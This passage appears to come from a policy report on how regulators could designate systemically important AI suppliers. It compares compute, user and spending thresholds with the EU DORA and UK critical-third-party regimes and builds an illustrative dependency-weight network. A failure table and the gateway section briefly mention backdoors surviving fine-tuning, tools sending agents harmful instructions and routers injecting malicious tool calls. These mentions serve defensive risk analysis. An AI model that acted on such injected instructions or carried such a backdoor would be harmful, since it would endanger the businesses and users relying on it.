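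The fake nude pictures are a harder case because the harm does come from what a small model can do. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute are dangerous and would leave them partly to other rules, which is reasonable as long as those rules exist. But a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations does not cover everything in AI that could cause a systemic failure.

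### Services with no training compute

A training-compute threshold cannot cover infrastructure that was never trained, such as a tool server that checks postal addresses, a gateway that routes calls by fixed rules, or the network that carries those calls. Lowering the threshold, for example from 10^25 operations to 10^20, would cover more small models but none of this infrastructure.

Adding up the training compute of the models an orchestrator calls would not give a very useful score. An orchestrator that calls Model L and Model S, the smaller invented model with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would score about 4.2 × 10^25, and so would a student's project that calls the same two models and has no users. Adding a third model would raise the score, although it might make the orchestrator's customers safer by giving them another model to fall back on. Hooker noted in 2024 that no law specified whether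 to add up compute this way for systems made of several models.

Regulators can measure a hosting company's computing capacity. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed. Regulators can use such a rule to identify large data centres, but not to tell whether a data centre's customers could move to another within hours.

User counts are more promising, because a regulator can count the users of any service, including an address checker. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as easy to measure and closely related to some risks, mainly accidents. They consider it a poor guide to others, such as the theft of a model before release, when it has no users. They therefore suggest using it alongside compute, not instead of it, to catch the most widely used models.

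A user count gives every user the same weight, regardless of how much each one depends on the service. Suppose 20,000 businesses use a service that draws maps on their websites, and each would lose 1% of its work if the maps disappeared. Another 400 businesses use an address checker, and each would lose 80% of its work without it. If all the businesses are the same size, losing the maps does as much damage as stopping 200 of them completely, and losing the address checker does as much as stopping 320. The address checker is therefore more important, even though the map service has fifty times as many users.

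### Designation by developer size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation more on the company than on individual models. Their sample legal text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose models. They compare this approach to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast it with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

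This approach has advantages where the danger comes from capability. It would cover both o1 and o1-mini, because the same company made them. It would also cover a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, a theft of trade secrets that would let someone else build one, and many small models working together. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience treating related firms as one, and there are few companies to watch.

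ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three American states with laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, including California. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the law has the weaknesses of a compute threshold. The revenue test also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, while a test based on spending would cover it.

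Developer size is a weaker guide to dependence. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most widely deployed systems, which they consider the most systemically risky, to come mainly from the leading developers. That may be right for models, but the map service shows that wide deployment is not the same as heavy dependence, and the firm behind the address checker has only three people.

The table applies three tests to five invented cases. It uses the EU's numbers for compute and business users, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's for spending. The AI Act applies the user test only to models, but the table extends it to other services.

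| Case | Over 10^25 operations | At least 10,000 business users | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's unreleased model, trained with 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same laboratory's small reasoning model, with 4 × 10^24 operations and 50,000 business users | No | Yes | Yes |
| A small firm's model, with 10^24 operations, on which 60 payment companies depend | No | No | No |
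| An orchestrator with 12,000 business users and no models of its own | No figure | Yes | No |
| The address checker, with 400 business users | No figure | No | No |

A law that designated anything meeting at least one test would still miss the payment companies' model and the address checker. Lowering the user threshold to 60 would catch both, but also a vast number of services that customers could easily do without for a week. To pick out the two that matter, a regulator has to know what customers would lose if each service failed and how quickly they could replace it. EU financial supervisors ask similar questions about banks' technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

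## How financial regulators designate technology suppliers by dependence

European financial supervisors already designate technology companies according to who depends on them. Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the matching EU agencies for banks and for insurers and pension funds can name a supplier of information and communication technology (ICT) as a "critical ICT third-party provider" and oversee it directly. They need to know how badly the financial sector would cope without the supplier, not how capable its technology is.

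### The two steps of the DORA test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* sets out a two-step test that EU financial regulators use to designate technology suppliers. They first use numerical criteria to narrow a large number of suppliers down to a short list, then examine the suppliers on it in depth. If a supplier belongs to a group of companies, the regulators assess the group as a whole.

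Step 1 covers only services that support a customer's "critical or important functions", roughly those whose disruption would seriously harm the customer's finances or interrupt its services. A bank counts if it runs its payments on a supplier's software, but not if it only uses the supplier to book meeting rooms. The AI Act counts business users regardless of what they use the model for.

Step 1 has six criteria, and a supplier must meet the first four and at least one of the last two. DORA calls any firm it covers a "financial entity", which includes banks, payment institutions and insurers.

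| Criterion | What the agencies measure | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Share of the entities in a category whose critical functions the supplier supports | At least 10% |
| 1.2 | Share of the category's assets that those entities hold | At least 10%, in the same category |
| 2.1 | Systemically important banks among the customers | One global institution, or three others, or one other with a score above 3,000 |
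| 2.2 | Other customers that national authorities have identified as systemic | One securities depository, central counterparty, trading venue or trade repository, or three entities of other kinds |
| 4.1 | Share of the entities in a category that have no alternative supplier with enough capacity | At least 10%, unless 4.2 reaches it |
| 4.2 | Share of the entities in a category that would find it highly difficult to move the service elsewhere | At least 10%, unless 4.1 reaches it |

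The formulas for the first two are simple fractions:

share of entities = entities in the category whose critical functions the supplier supports ÷ all entities in the category

share of assets = assets of those same entities ÷ assets of all EU entities in the category

The agencies assess each category separately, so a supplier with 10% of the entities and 10% of the assets in a single category passes this part, while a supplier with 9% of each in every category fails. The share of entities is easy to reach in small categories, since one customer out of eight is 12.5%.

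For criteria 2.1 and 2.2, the agencies rely on lists made by other supervisors. The global institutions are those whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and the others matter mainly to the EU or one of its countries. National authorities score these other institutions on a scale where all of a country's banks total 10,000 points. A bank above 3,000 therefore accounts for about 30% or more of its country's banking on the measures used. A supplier can meet criterion 2.1 by serving that bank alone.

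Criteria 4.1 and 4.2 are also fractions, and the denominator is again every entity in the category, including those that have never used the supplier. A supplier with few customers can therefore fail these criteria even if none of those customers can switch to another supplier.

The numbering skips 3 because the third criterion, the importance of the functions that a service supports, has no numerical test of its own. The other criteria already count only critical functions, and the agencies look at the matter more closely in step 2. There they consider:

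- how severely customers' operations would suffer if the supplier discontinued its services, and how many customers that would affect;
- how far the supplier depends on the same subcontractors that support critical functions elsewhere in finance;
- whether the supplier's systemically important customers also depend on one another, for example because one provides payment or settlement services to the rest;
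- whether the service is itself critical to the customers' activities;
- whether real alternatives exist, given the number of suppliers in the market and the cost of moving data and work between them.

None of these has a number or weight. Step 1 is mechanical enough for a supplier that knows its customers to check its own position, but step 2 gives the agencies considerable discretion.

### A supplier just below the line

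Suppose the EU has 100 payment institutions, and a supplier supports critical functions at 12 of them. Together, those 12 hold 9% of the total assets of all 100.

- Share of entities: 12 ÷ 100 = 12%, above the limit.
- Share of assets: 9%, below the limit.

Unless the supplier qualifies in another category, it fails step 1, and the agencies don't assess what an outage would do. If the 12 institutions grew faster than their competitors and came to hold 11% of the assets, the supplier would meet both criteria, even though its services and customers had not changed.

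Assets are also an odd measure of a payment institution's importance. It matters because of the money that passes through it each day, and its balance sheet can be small by comparison.

The supplier must also be hard to replace. At least 10 of the 100 institutions must have no alternative or find it highly difficult to switch. Only 12 are customers, so this must be true of at least 10 of those 12. If three of them could switch easily, the share would be 9% and the supplier would not meet the threshold.

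Designation also depends on which kinds of institution use the supplier. Three payment institutions that national authorities regard as systemic would satisfy criterion 2.2, but they would not count towards criterion 2.1 because they are not banks. The regulation requires a supplier to meet all the criteria in step 1, so a supplier that all 100 payment institutions relied on would fail if no systemically important bank used it.

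That result matters for the two invented services that the tests of compute, users and spending all missed. The small firm's model on which 60 payment companies depended would fail step 1 unless a systemically important bank also used it. The other service was the address checker with 400 business users. DORA covers only finance, so the checker's insurance customers would count, but most of its users, including shops and parcel firms, would not. Even a test based on dependence can therefore miss a service if the law counts only certain customers.

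### The European designations

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025. The agencies started with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They then worked with national supervisors to assess the suppliers and notified those they considered critical. These suppliers could respond with a reasoned statement before the final decision.

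The list has 19 names. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* mentions the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms company Orange and the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services. These companies do very different things, as one would expect from a test of dependence.

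None of the designated suppliers is a specialist AI developer. This may be because financial firms had only begun to use outside models for important work when they filled in their registers. Some firms may also have bought their models through a cloud company. Google and Microsoft both sell access to models, so the agencies may already oversee part of the supply.

The list still had 19 suppliers in July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*, and no newer list seems to have appeared by early December. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, agency officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable and announced no designation, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the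 joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reported that the law "could eventually reach specialist AI companies".

Designation gives a supplier a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect the supplier, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. ESMA says the aim is to ensure that suppliers manage their risks well enough to keep services running. This aim addresses the danger from dependence much more directly than the AI Act's duties do.

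### The British regime

The United Kingdom has a similar regime with no numerical threshold in the law. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and the number and type of financial firms that use them.

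The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains how the three choose candidates. They first assess concentration, meaning how many firms use the supplier and how important those firms are, both across finance and within particular parts of it. They then assess materiality by looking for ways that trouble at the supplier could create, amplify or spread risk. Last, they consider anything else that could give the supplier a systemic impact.

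The regulators do not treat concentration as a problem in itself. They also do not treat a customer's own view as decisive, since a service can be vital to one firm without mattering to the system. That is sensible, but a supplier can't tell from the public criteria whether it is close to designation, whereas step 1 of the EU test gives it a rough idea.

Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), a supplier usually gets three months to make its case, and the Treasury aims to decide on designation within three more. It designates a legal entity and tells that entity which of its services are material. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a supplier.

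The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four providers for infrastructure.

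On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. The government expects the list to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is better known as an asset manager, but it also supplies other institutions with the Aladdin investment platform. Form3, which provides payment technology, is far less well known than the cloud companies. Its inclusion suggests that the British test can identify specialised suppliers that a test of size would miss.

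The Treasury has not designated a specialist model developer either. A parliamentary committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. So far the Treasury has acted only on the part about cloud providers.

Oversight covers only the services that matter to finance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that suppliers must manage risks to those services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. The regulators can also make rules, give directions and ban a supplier from serving financial firms. They may impose a ban only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten financial stability. A similar condition would improve the AI Act's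 power to withdraw a model from the market.

### How much finance relies on the same AI suppliers

Whether AI developers would meet such tests depends on what financial firms use their models for. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about this, and *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the 2026 results. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems firms rated most important, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

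The second increase matters more, because tests like DORA's cover only important functions. Systems for these functions fell from 16% to about 7% of the total, but their number rose. The number from outside suppliers must therefore have grown by more than half, at least among the firms that answered. Ten firms reported 43% of all systems, so the overall percentages mostly describe large users and may not apply to a small insurer.

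Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. This limits what a regulator can learn by asking customers, because a bank that knows little about the model inside a product may be unable to say how long it could manage without that model. Even so, 40% of respondents already regarded critical dependencies on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to within three years.

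The surveys show less clearly how many firms share a supplier. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named but only 44% of the model providers, so the supply of models was less concentrated at that time than the supply of cloud services.

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These are percentages of respondents, whereas the Bank's are percentages of supplier mentions, so the two surveys can't show whether concentration has increased.

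OpenAI's 76% is far above DORA's 10%, but it includes banks that only use a chatbot to draft emails, which would not count in step 1. The four percentages add up to 183%, so respondents used nearly two of these developers each on average. Some could presumably move work from one developer to another in an outage, but only if they had prepared for it. The two developers may also share a weakness, because the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry respondents.

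The European Central Bank (ECB) raised a similar concern in research it published on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the argument that a shared technology can expose institutions to the same risk even if they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring at one bank and fraud detection at another. The ECB paper calls for stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on AI use. The ECB also advises institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

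### How far this is network analysis

In network terms, step 1 of the DORA test counts a supplier's links to financial firms. Criterion 1.1 gives every firm in a category the same weight, and criterion 1.2 weights each firm by its assets. Criteria 2.1 and 2.2 make a supplier more important if its customers are important. All four criteria cover only direct dependents. The agencies do not compute a centrality score or add up losses as a failure spreads.

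Step 1 also does not measure how much of a customer's work stops if the supplier fails. Suppose two suppliers each support critical functions at 12 payment institutions with 11% of the category's assets. One supplier's failure would stop 90% of its customers' work, and the other's would stop 15%. If work is proportional to assets, the category would lose 0.11 × 0.90 = 9.9% of its work in the first failure and 0.11 × 0.15 = 1.65% in the second. Criteria 1.1 and 1.2 do not distinguish between the two suppliers. The agencies can do so in step 2, when they consider the intensity of the impact, but the regulation gives no formula for this.

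The method for identifying global systemically important banks, which the BIS has summarised, scores each bank in five equally weighted categories, including interconnectedness and substitutability. Interconnectedness combines what a bank has lent to other financial firms, what it owes them and the securities it has issued. Substitutability combines the payments a bank handles, the assets it holds in custody, the securities it underwrites and its trading volume. Each figure is a share of the total for a large sample of banks, so a bank that handles 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 out of 10,000 on that indicator. The method therefore uses market share to infer how hard a bank is to replace, whereas DORA's criteria 4.1 and 4.2 concern whether customers have an alternative. DORA's approach is better suited to software, where a supplier with a large share may be easy to replace and a tiny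 one may be hard to replace. Neither method uses a record of the links between individual institutions.

Financial supervisors also mostly think of failure as interruption. The step 2 criterion on intensity refers to "discontinuing" a service, but a model can fail without stopping. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a model whose credit decisions get steadily worse as the lender moves into a new group of customers. The model keeps answering on time, so a monitor that checks only for outages detects no problem. The British law, which refers to "a failure in, or disruption to" a service, is probably easier to apply to such cases.

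Indirect dependence is harder to deal with. Shelby points out that a firm cannot see how many others rely on the same model. Regulators are better placed to see this, and the European Commission wants the agencies to assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. But the formulas in step 1 refer to services that a supplier provides to financial entities, and they don't specify how to count a service that reaches those entities through another company.

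Suppose five software vendors each support critical functions at four payment institutions out of 100, with no overlap, and all five products stop working without the same developer's model. Each vendor serves 4% of the institutions and fails the designation test. The developer has no contract with any payment institution, so its share is 0% if the agencies count only direct customers, although its failure would stop critical functions at 20 of the 100. To calculate that 20%, the agencies need to know which model each vendor uses and whether the vendor could replace it.

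## Defining the network: what counts as a node, a dependency and a weight

A regulator has to decide what counts as a node before it can count the payment institutions that depend on one developer through five different vendors. A node could be a version of a model, a whole family of models, a provider, a tool server, an orchestrator or the cloud that hosts them. This choice alone can change which supplier ranks first.

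### The unit

OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 400 models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 15 September 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna first with 17.4 trillion tokens, ahead of a Tencent model with 13.6 trillion and a DeepSeek model with 11.5 trillion. But DeepSeek had three versions in the top ten, which together processed 23.8 trillion tokens, and Tencent had two, which processed 17.9 trillion. Adding up the top-ten versions by developer moves OpenAI from first to third, although OpenAI may have had other versions further down the list.

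Version-level nodes go out of date quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a leading version's share of revenue on OpenRouter typically halves in twelve weeks and falls by three quarters in twenty. If a designation took six months to prepare, most of the version's customers might have left by then. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a version thoroughly to move more slowly, so an old version could still matter a great deal to a hospital, for example.

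Company-level nodes last longer but hide differences. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws a network of organizations and notes that nobody has settled whether Google DeepMind is a separate organization or part of Google or Alphabet. Merging too much can distort the results. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) compared a network of 243,399 Hungarian firms with a version that merged them into industries, and found that merging caused errors of up to 37% in the estimated economic losses.

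A reasonable rule is to treat the unit that fails as a whole as the node. If a provider's login system breaks, all its models become unreachable, so the node should be the provider. If an update makes only one version of a model unreliable, the node should be that version. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, in a public software repository. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran its official packaged image were unaffected, so treating LiteLLM as a single node would have overstated the damage.

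Tool servers raise the same problem. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,060 of them and explains that some run remotely and others on the user's own machine. If the developer of a locally run server goes out of business, existing copies keep working. But nearly all the servers written in Java rely on the Spring software framework, so a flaw in Spring could affect many of them at once. The node should be the hosted service when assessing outages and the shared code when assessing software flaws.

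Since the law usually designates companies, a regulator can map individual services first and then combine them by owner. When combining them, it should count a business that uses two of a provider's models only once. A business that keeps one of those models as a backup for the other is protected if one model fails, but would lose both if the provider failed.

### The direction of an edge

A dependency edge follows the path of a failure, so it runs opposite to the call. When the airline's assistant calls the seat-data server, the arrow points from the server to the assistant. An analyst who drew the arrows from call records without reversing them would give high scores to applications with many suppliers instead of suppliers with many dependents.

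Cen and colleagues draw arrows in the same direction, but their network also includes investments and partnerships, and the partnership arrows point both ways. In one partnership, IBM builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform. A map of outages should show this as a single arrow from OpenAI to IBM. It should usually leave out investments, because a service doesn't stop the day its investor gets into trouble.

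Arrows can also form a loop. For example, a cloud company might use a model to manage the data centres that the model runs in. Neither is then clearly upstream of the other, and a method that follows failures along the arrows needs a rule for when to stop.

### Kinds of link and kinds of failure

The effect of a failure depends on how the customer uses the supplier. A supplier can stop working, keep working but give wrong answers, or come under an attacker's control.

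| Link | Outage | Silently wrong output | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a model | Work that needs the model stops | Errors enter answers and actions | An attacker can read requests and steer answers |
| Is fine-tuned from a model | No immediate effect if the customer has its own copy | The customer's model may inherit the fault | A hidden backdoor may survive the fine-tuning |
| Uses a tool | Work that needs the tool stops | The agent acts on false data | An attacker can send the agent harmful instructions |
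| Is routed through a gateway | Calls stop even if every model works | Calls go to the wrong model or lose information | An attacker can read requests and change actions |
| Is hosted on a cloud | Everything on the host stops | Stored data may become corrupt | An attacker may reach everything on the host |

Two services can have more than one of these links between them. A company that fine-tunes a model and downloads the result can keep using it during an outage at the original developer. If the fine-tuned model still runs on the developer's computers, the company also has a hosting link and loses access immediately. In an earlier paper, Cen, Aspen Hopkins and others add that a change to an upstream model can break products built on it, and that the companies behind those products may be unable to undo the damage.

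Gateways are especially exposed to compromise. Encryption usually ends at the gateway, so the operator can see prompts, tool calls and credentials, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). The paper cites a study of 428 routers that found cases where malicious code was inserted into tool calls, and one transfer of money out of a wallet the researchers controlled.

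### What a fallback supplier can and cannot do

A fallback is a second supplier that takes over when the first one fails. It can save most of the work if it receives the information it needs. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 switches between models mid-conversation. The second model could use an earlier fact in 99.2% of cases when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message. Pandey and Singh both work for a gateway company, and their comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since many applications already send the whole conversation with every request.

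More worryingly, when their stress test ran 100 conversations at once, repeated retries exceeded the fallback provider's usage limit and locked everyone out. Spacing out the retries fixed this, but a fallback that can handle one customer may still lack the capacity to take on all of a large provider's customers at once.

A fallback is less useful when a model gives wrong output without an error, because nothing triggers the switch. A company could run two models all the time and compare their answers, but this works only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but from only a few questions.

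A fallback may not help at all when a supplier is compromised. The malicious LiteLLM code searched for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers, so a customer could have switched to another gateway within seconds and still lost all its keys. A fallback can even increase the danger, because a second supplier with access to the same keys gives attackers another way in. LiteLLM also warned that some people might have installed the code without choosing to, because an agent framework or tool server they used depended on it.

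Each edge therefore needs a separate weight for each kind of failure. The calculations below are for outages, which are the easiest to estimate.

### Calculating a dependency weight

For an outage of a given length, an analyst can estimate the share of a service's work that is lost from four facts about the service:

weight = a × c × (1 − s × (1 − t ÷ H))

- *a* is the share of the service's work that uses the supplier.
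- *c* is criticality, the share of that work that stops without the supplier.
- *s* is substitutability, the share of the stopped work that a replacement can take over.
- *t* is the time it takes to switch, and *H* is the length of the outage. If *t* is longer than *H*, the replacement comes too late and the weight is just *a* × *c*.

Suppose a shopping assistant uses a large model for 80% of its work. Without the model, 75% of that work stops, and fixed menus handle the rest. The company has a second model, but it has tested it only on simple questions, so it can take over just 20% of the stopped work, and switching takes four hours. For a 24-hour outage:

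0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − 4 ÷ 24)) = 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.5

If the company prepared the second model to take over 90% of the stopped work, the weight would fall to 0.15. If the company could also switch instantly, the weight would be 0.06. But if switching took four hours and the outage lasted only four hours, the weight would be 0.6 however good the replacement was. Because the weight depends on the length of the outage, the analyst has to state that length alongside it.

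The concept of criticality comes from research on factories. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, treat rubber as essential to a tyre maker, which can produce nothing without it. They treat consulting as non-essential in the short term, so losing it reduces output only in proportion.

Substitutability is easy to overestimate. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) report in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that 70% of OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers. But an account that uses one model for code and another for translation may have no tested replacement for either. For tools, Guo and colleagues found that 81% of the programs that connect applications to tool servers supported only one connection, so they could not keep a second server connected on standby.

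### Why call volume misleads

A supplier's share of calls can be a misleading weight because it doesn't measure how much the customer would lose if the supplier failed. Suppose a parcel firm's agent makes 20 calls to a model to polish each customer message and one call to check the address. The model receives 95% of the calls, but the firm can't ship any parcels without the address checker, whereas losing the model only makes its messages plainer and does almost no harm.

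Token counts are also a flawed measure because agents often reread the same stored text. Borri and colleagues found that such rereading had grown to roughly 40% to 50% of all tokens by April 2026. OpenRouter cautions that its token and request charts do not measure users or spending.

Among 91,595 Hungarian firms, Diem and colleagues identified 32 whose failure would each affect about 23% of the economy's output, though some of the 32 were thousands of times larger than others. For most other firms, size was a fairly good guide to the damage their failure would cause. Volume may therefore be an acceptable first guess for ordinary suppliers, but it fails for the suppliers a regulator most wants to find.

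Deleting small links to simplify the map is also risky. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, estimated the production networks of six economies from public totals. Links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending accounted for at least 88% of the firms that a supplier could reach in two steps. Removing these links made the failure of the most important firms look far more damaging than in the full network, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

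### The example network

The example network has eight nodes. Four are suppliers: a large model L, a small model S, a gateway G, and a tool server T that looks up addresses. (L and S are not the Model L and Model S of the earlier compute estimates.) The other four are applications. A is the shopping assistant, B is a language tutor, C handles insurance claims, and D dispatches ambulances using fixed rules and needs no model.

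Each row of the table shows a supplier, and each column shows a service that depends on it. The weights are for a 24-hour outage.

| Supplier | G | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| S | 0.6 | – | – | – | – |
| G | – | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | – |
| T | – | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The 0.5 from L to A is the weight calculated above. B and C have no direct link to either model, but they depend on both through G. The weights for C add up to 1.3 because some claims need both G and T. If G and T both failed, C would lose at most all its work.

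Only L exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold. It took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, fifty times the threshold. S took 8 × 10^24, slightly below it, and G and T have no training compute.

Applications A, B, C and D account for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the total value. The analyst gives the suppliers no separate value, because their value lies in what the applications do with them and would otherwise be counted twice. If people also chatted with L directly, the analyst would add the chat service as another application.

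### What each application is worth

A regulator could base those four values on revenue, the number of users or points for essential public functions. The table uses invented figures to compare the three.

| Application | Revenue | Share of revenue | Registered users | Share of users | Public-function points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping | €40 million | 0.4 | 2 million | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 |
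| B, language tutor | €30 million | 0.3 | 7 million | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C, insurance claims | €20 million | 0.2 | 1 million | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| D, ambulances | €10 million | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 6 | 0.6 |

A is the most valuable application by revenue, B by users and D by public function. The network and its weights are the same under all three measures, but an outage at T, which stops D completely, removes a tenth of the total value by revenue, almost none by users and six tenths by public function.

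More data would not settle which measure is right. Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish a delayed ambulance from a delayed purchase, which the customer can make the next day. Hacker and colleagues include irreversible harm among the marks of systemic risk, which is a reason to give D more weight. User counts have a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But D's 2,000 users are dispatchers, so the count leaves out everyone who might need an ambulance. Points can reflect these differences, but somebody has to decide that an ambulance service deserves six and an insurer two. That is a political judgement, so legislators should make it, or at least set the rules for it, before anyone calculates a ranking. The example network uses revenue shares only because they are simple.

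## Collecting the data on dependencies

The example network uses invented weights. For a real network, a regulator has to get the weights from companies, and no single company knows everything about an edge. A model's provider knows which accounts send requests but not what the requests are for. The customer knows that, but may not know whose computers the model runs on.

### The record for one edge

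The table lists the minimum a regulator needs to know about an edge, with the edge from the large model L to the shopping assistant A as the example.

| Field | Example | Who holds it | What the regulator cannot compute without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and dependent | L's provider and the shop that runs A | Both | Any ranking, even a count of dependents |
| Exact model or server version | L, March release | The supplier, and the customer if it chose the version | Damage from a fault in one version |
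| Function supported | Answering shoppers and taking orders | The dependent | The value at stake, and so any ranking by loss |
| Share of work that uses the supplier, and share of that work that stops | 0.8 and 0.75 | The dependent, from logs and tests | The dependency weight |
| Fallback and switching time | A second model that can take over 0.2 of the stopped work after four hours | The dependent, if it has tested the switch | The weight for an outage of a given length |
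| Subcontractors | None | The supplier | Losses through indirect dependency |
| Hosting | The provider's own data centre | The supplier | Common-cause failures at a shared host |
| Start date, end date and date of last check | March 2026, open-ended, October 2026 | Both | Whether the edge still exists |

The share of work and the fallback are the hardest fields to fill in. A customer that has never lost a supplier is mostly guessing at how much of its work would stop, and the surest way to find out is to cut off its own access to the supplier for an hour on a quiet night. If the customer can't describe its fallback, a cautious analyst has to assume there isn't one. For A, that assumption raises the weight only from 0.5 to 0.6. But if A had prepared its second model well enough for a weight of 0.15, the same assumption would raise the weight from 0.15 to 0.6.

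The same supplier and customer may need more than one record in the data. For example, an insurer might use the latest version of a model to assess claims and an older version to draft letters, and a bad update could disrupt one job without affecting the other.

### What the DORA register contains

DORA requires every financial entity to keep a register of its technology contracts. These registers are probably the closest existing thing to a collection of edge records. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register as linked tables. For each contract, the entity gives the supplier, the type of service, the function it supports, and the start and end dates. If the function is critical or important, the entity adds the notice periods, the country the service comes from, and one of four levels of reliance, from "not significant" to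 "full".

In other tables, the entity states how many hours it allows itself to restore each function. For services that support critical functions, it also rates how easily the supplier could be replaced, on a four-step scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable", and states whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative supplier. Naming the alternative is optional.

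The most useful table for network analysis describes the supply chain. A direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's entry identifies the company that receives its service. If the 20 payment institutions that depend on one developer through five vendors filled in this table correctly, each register would list a vendor at rank 1 and the same developer at rank 2. A supervisor could then merge the registers using the companies' standard identifiers and see that all 20 institutions depend on that developer.

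That depends on each institution knowing what its vendor uses and judging how important each subcontractor is, because it has to list a subcontractor only if a disruption there would impair the security or continuity of a service behind a critical function. The ECB said in March 2026 that supervisors would pay more attention to subcontracting.

The register lists 19 types of service, none of them for AI models. A bank would probably record a hosted model under one of the cloud categories, along with its payroll software. The templates also have no field for the model's version or for the share of work that depends on it, although entities may add their own information.
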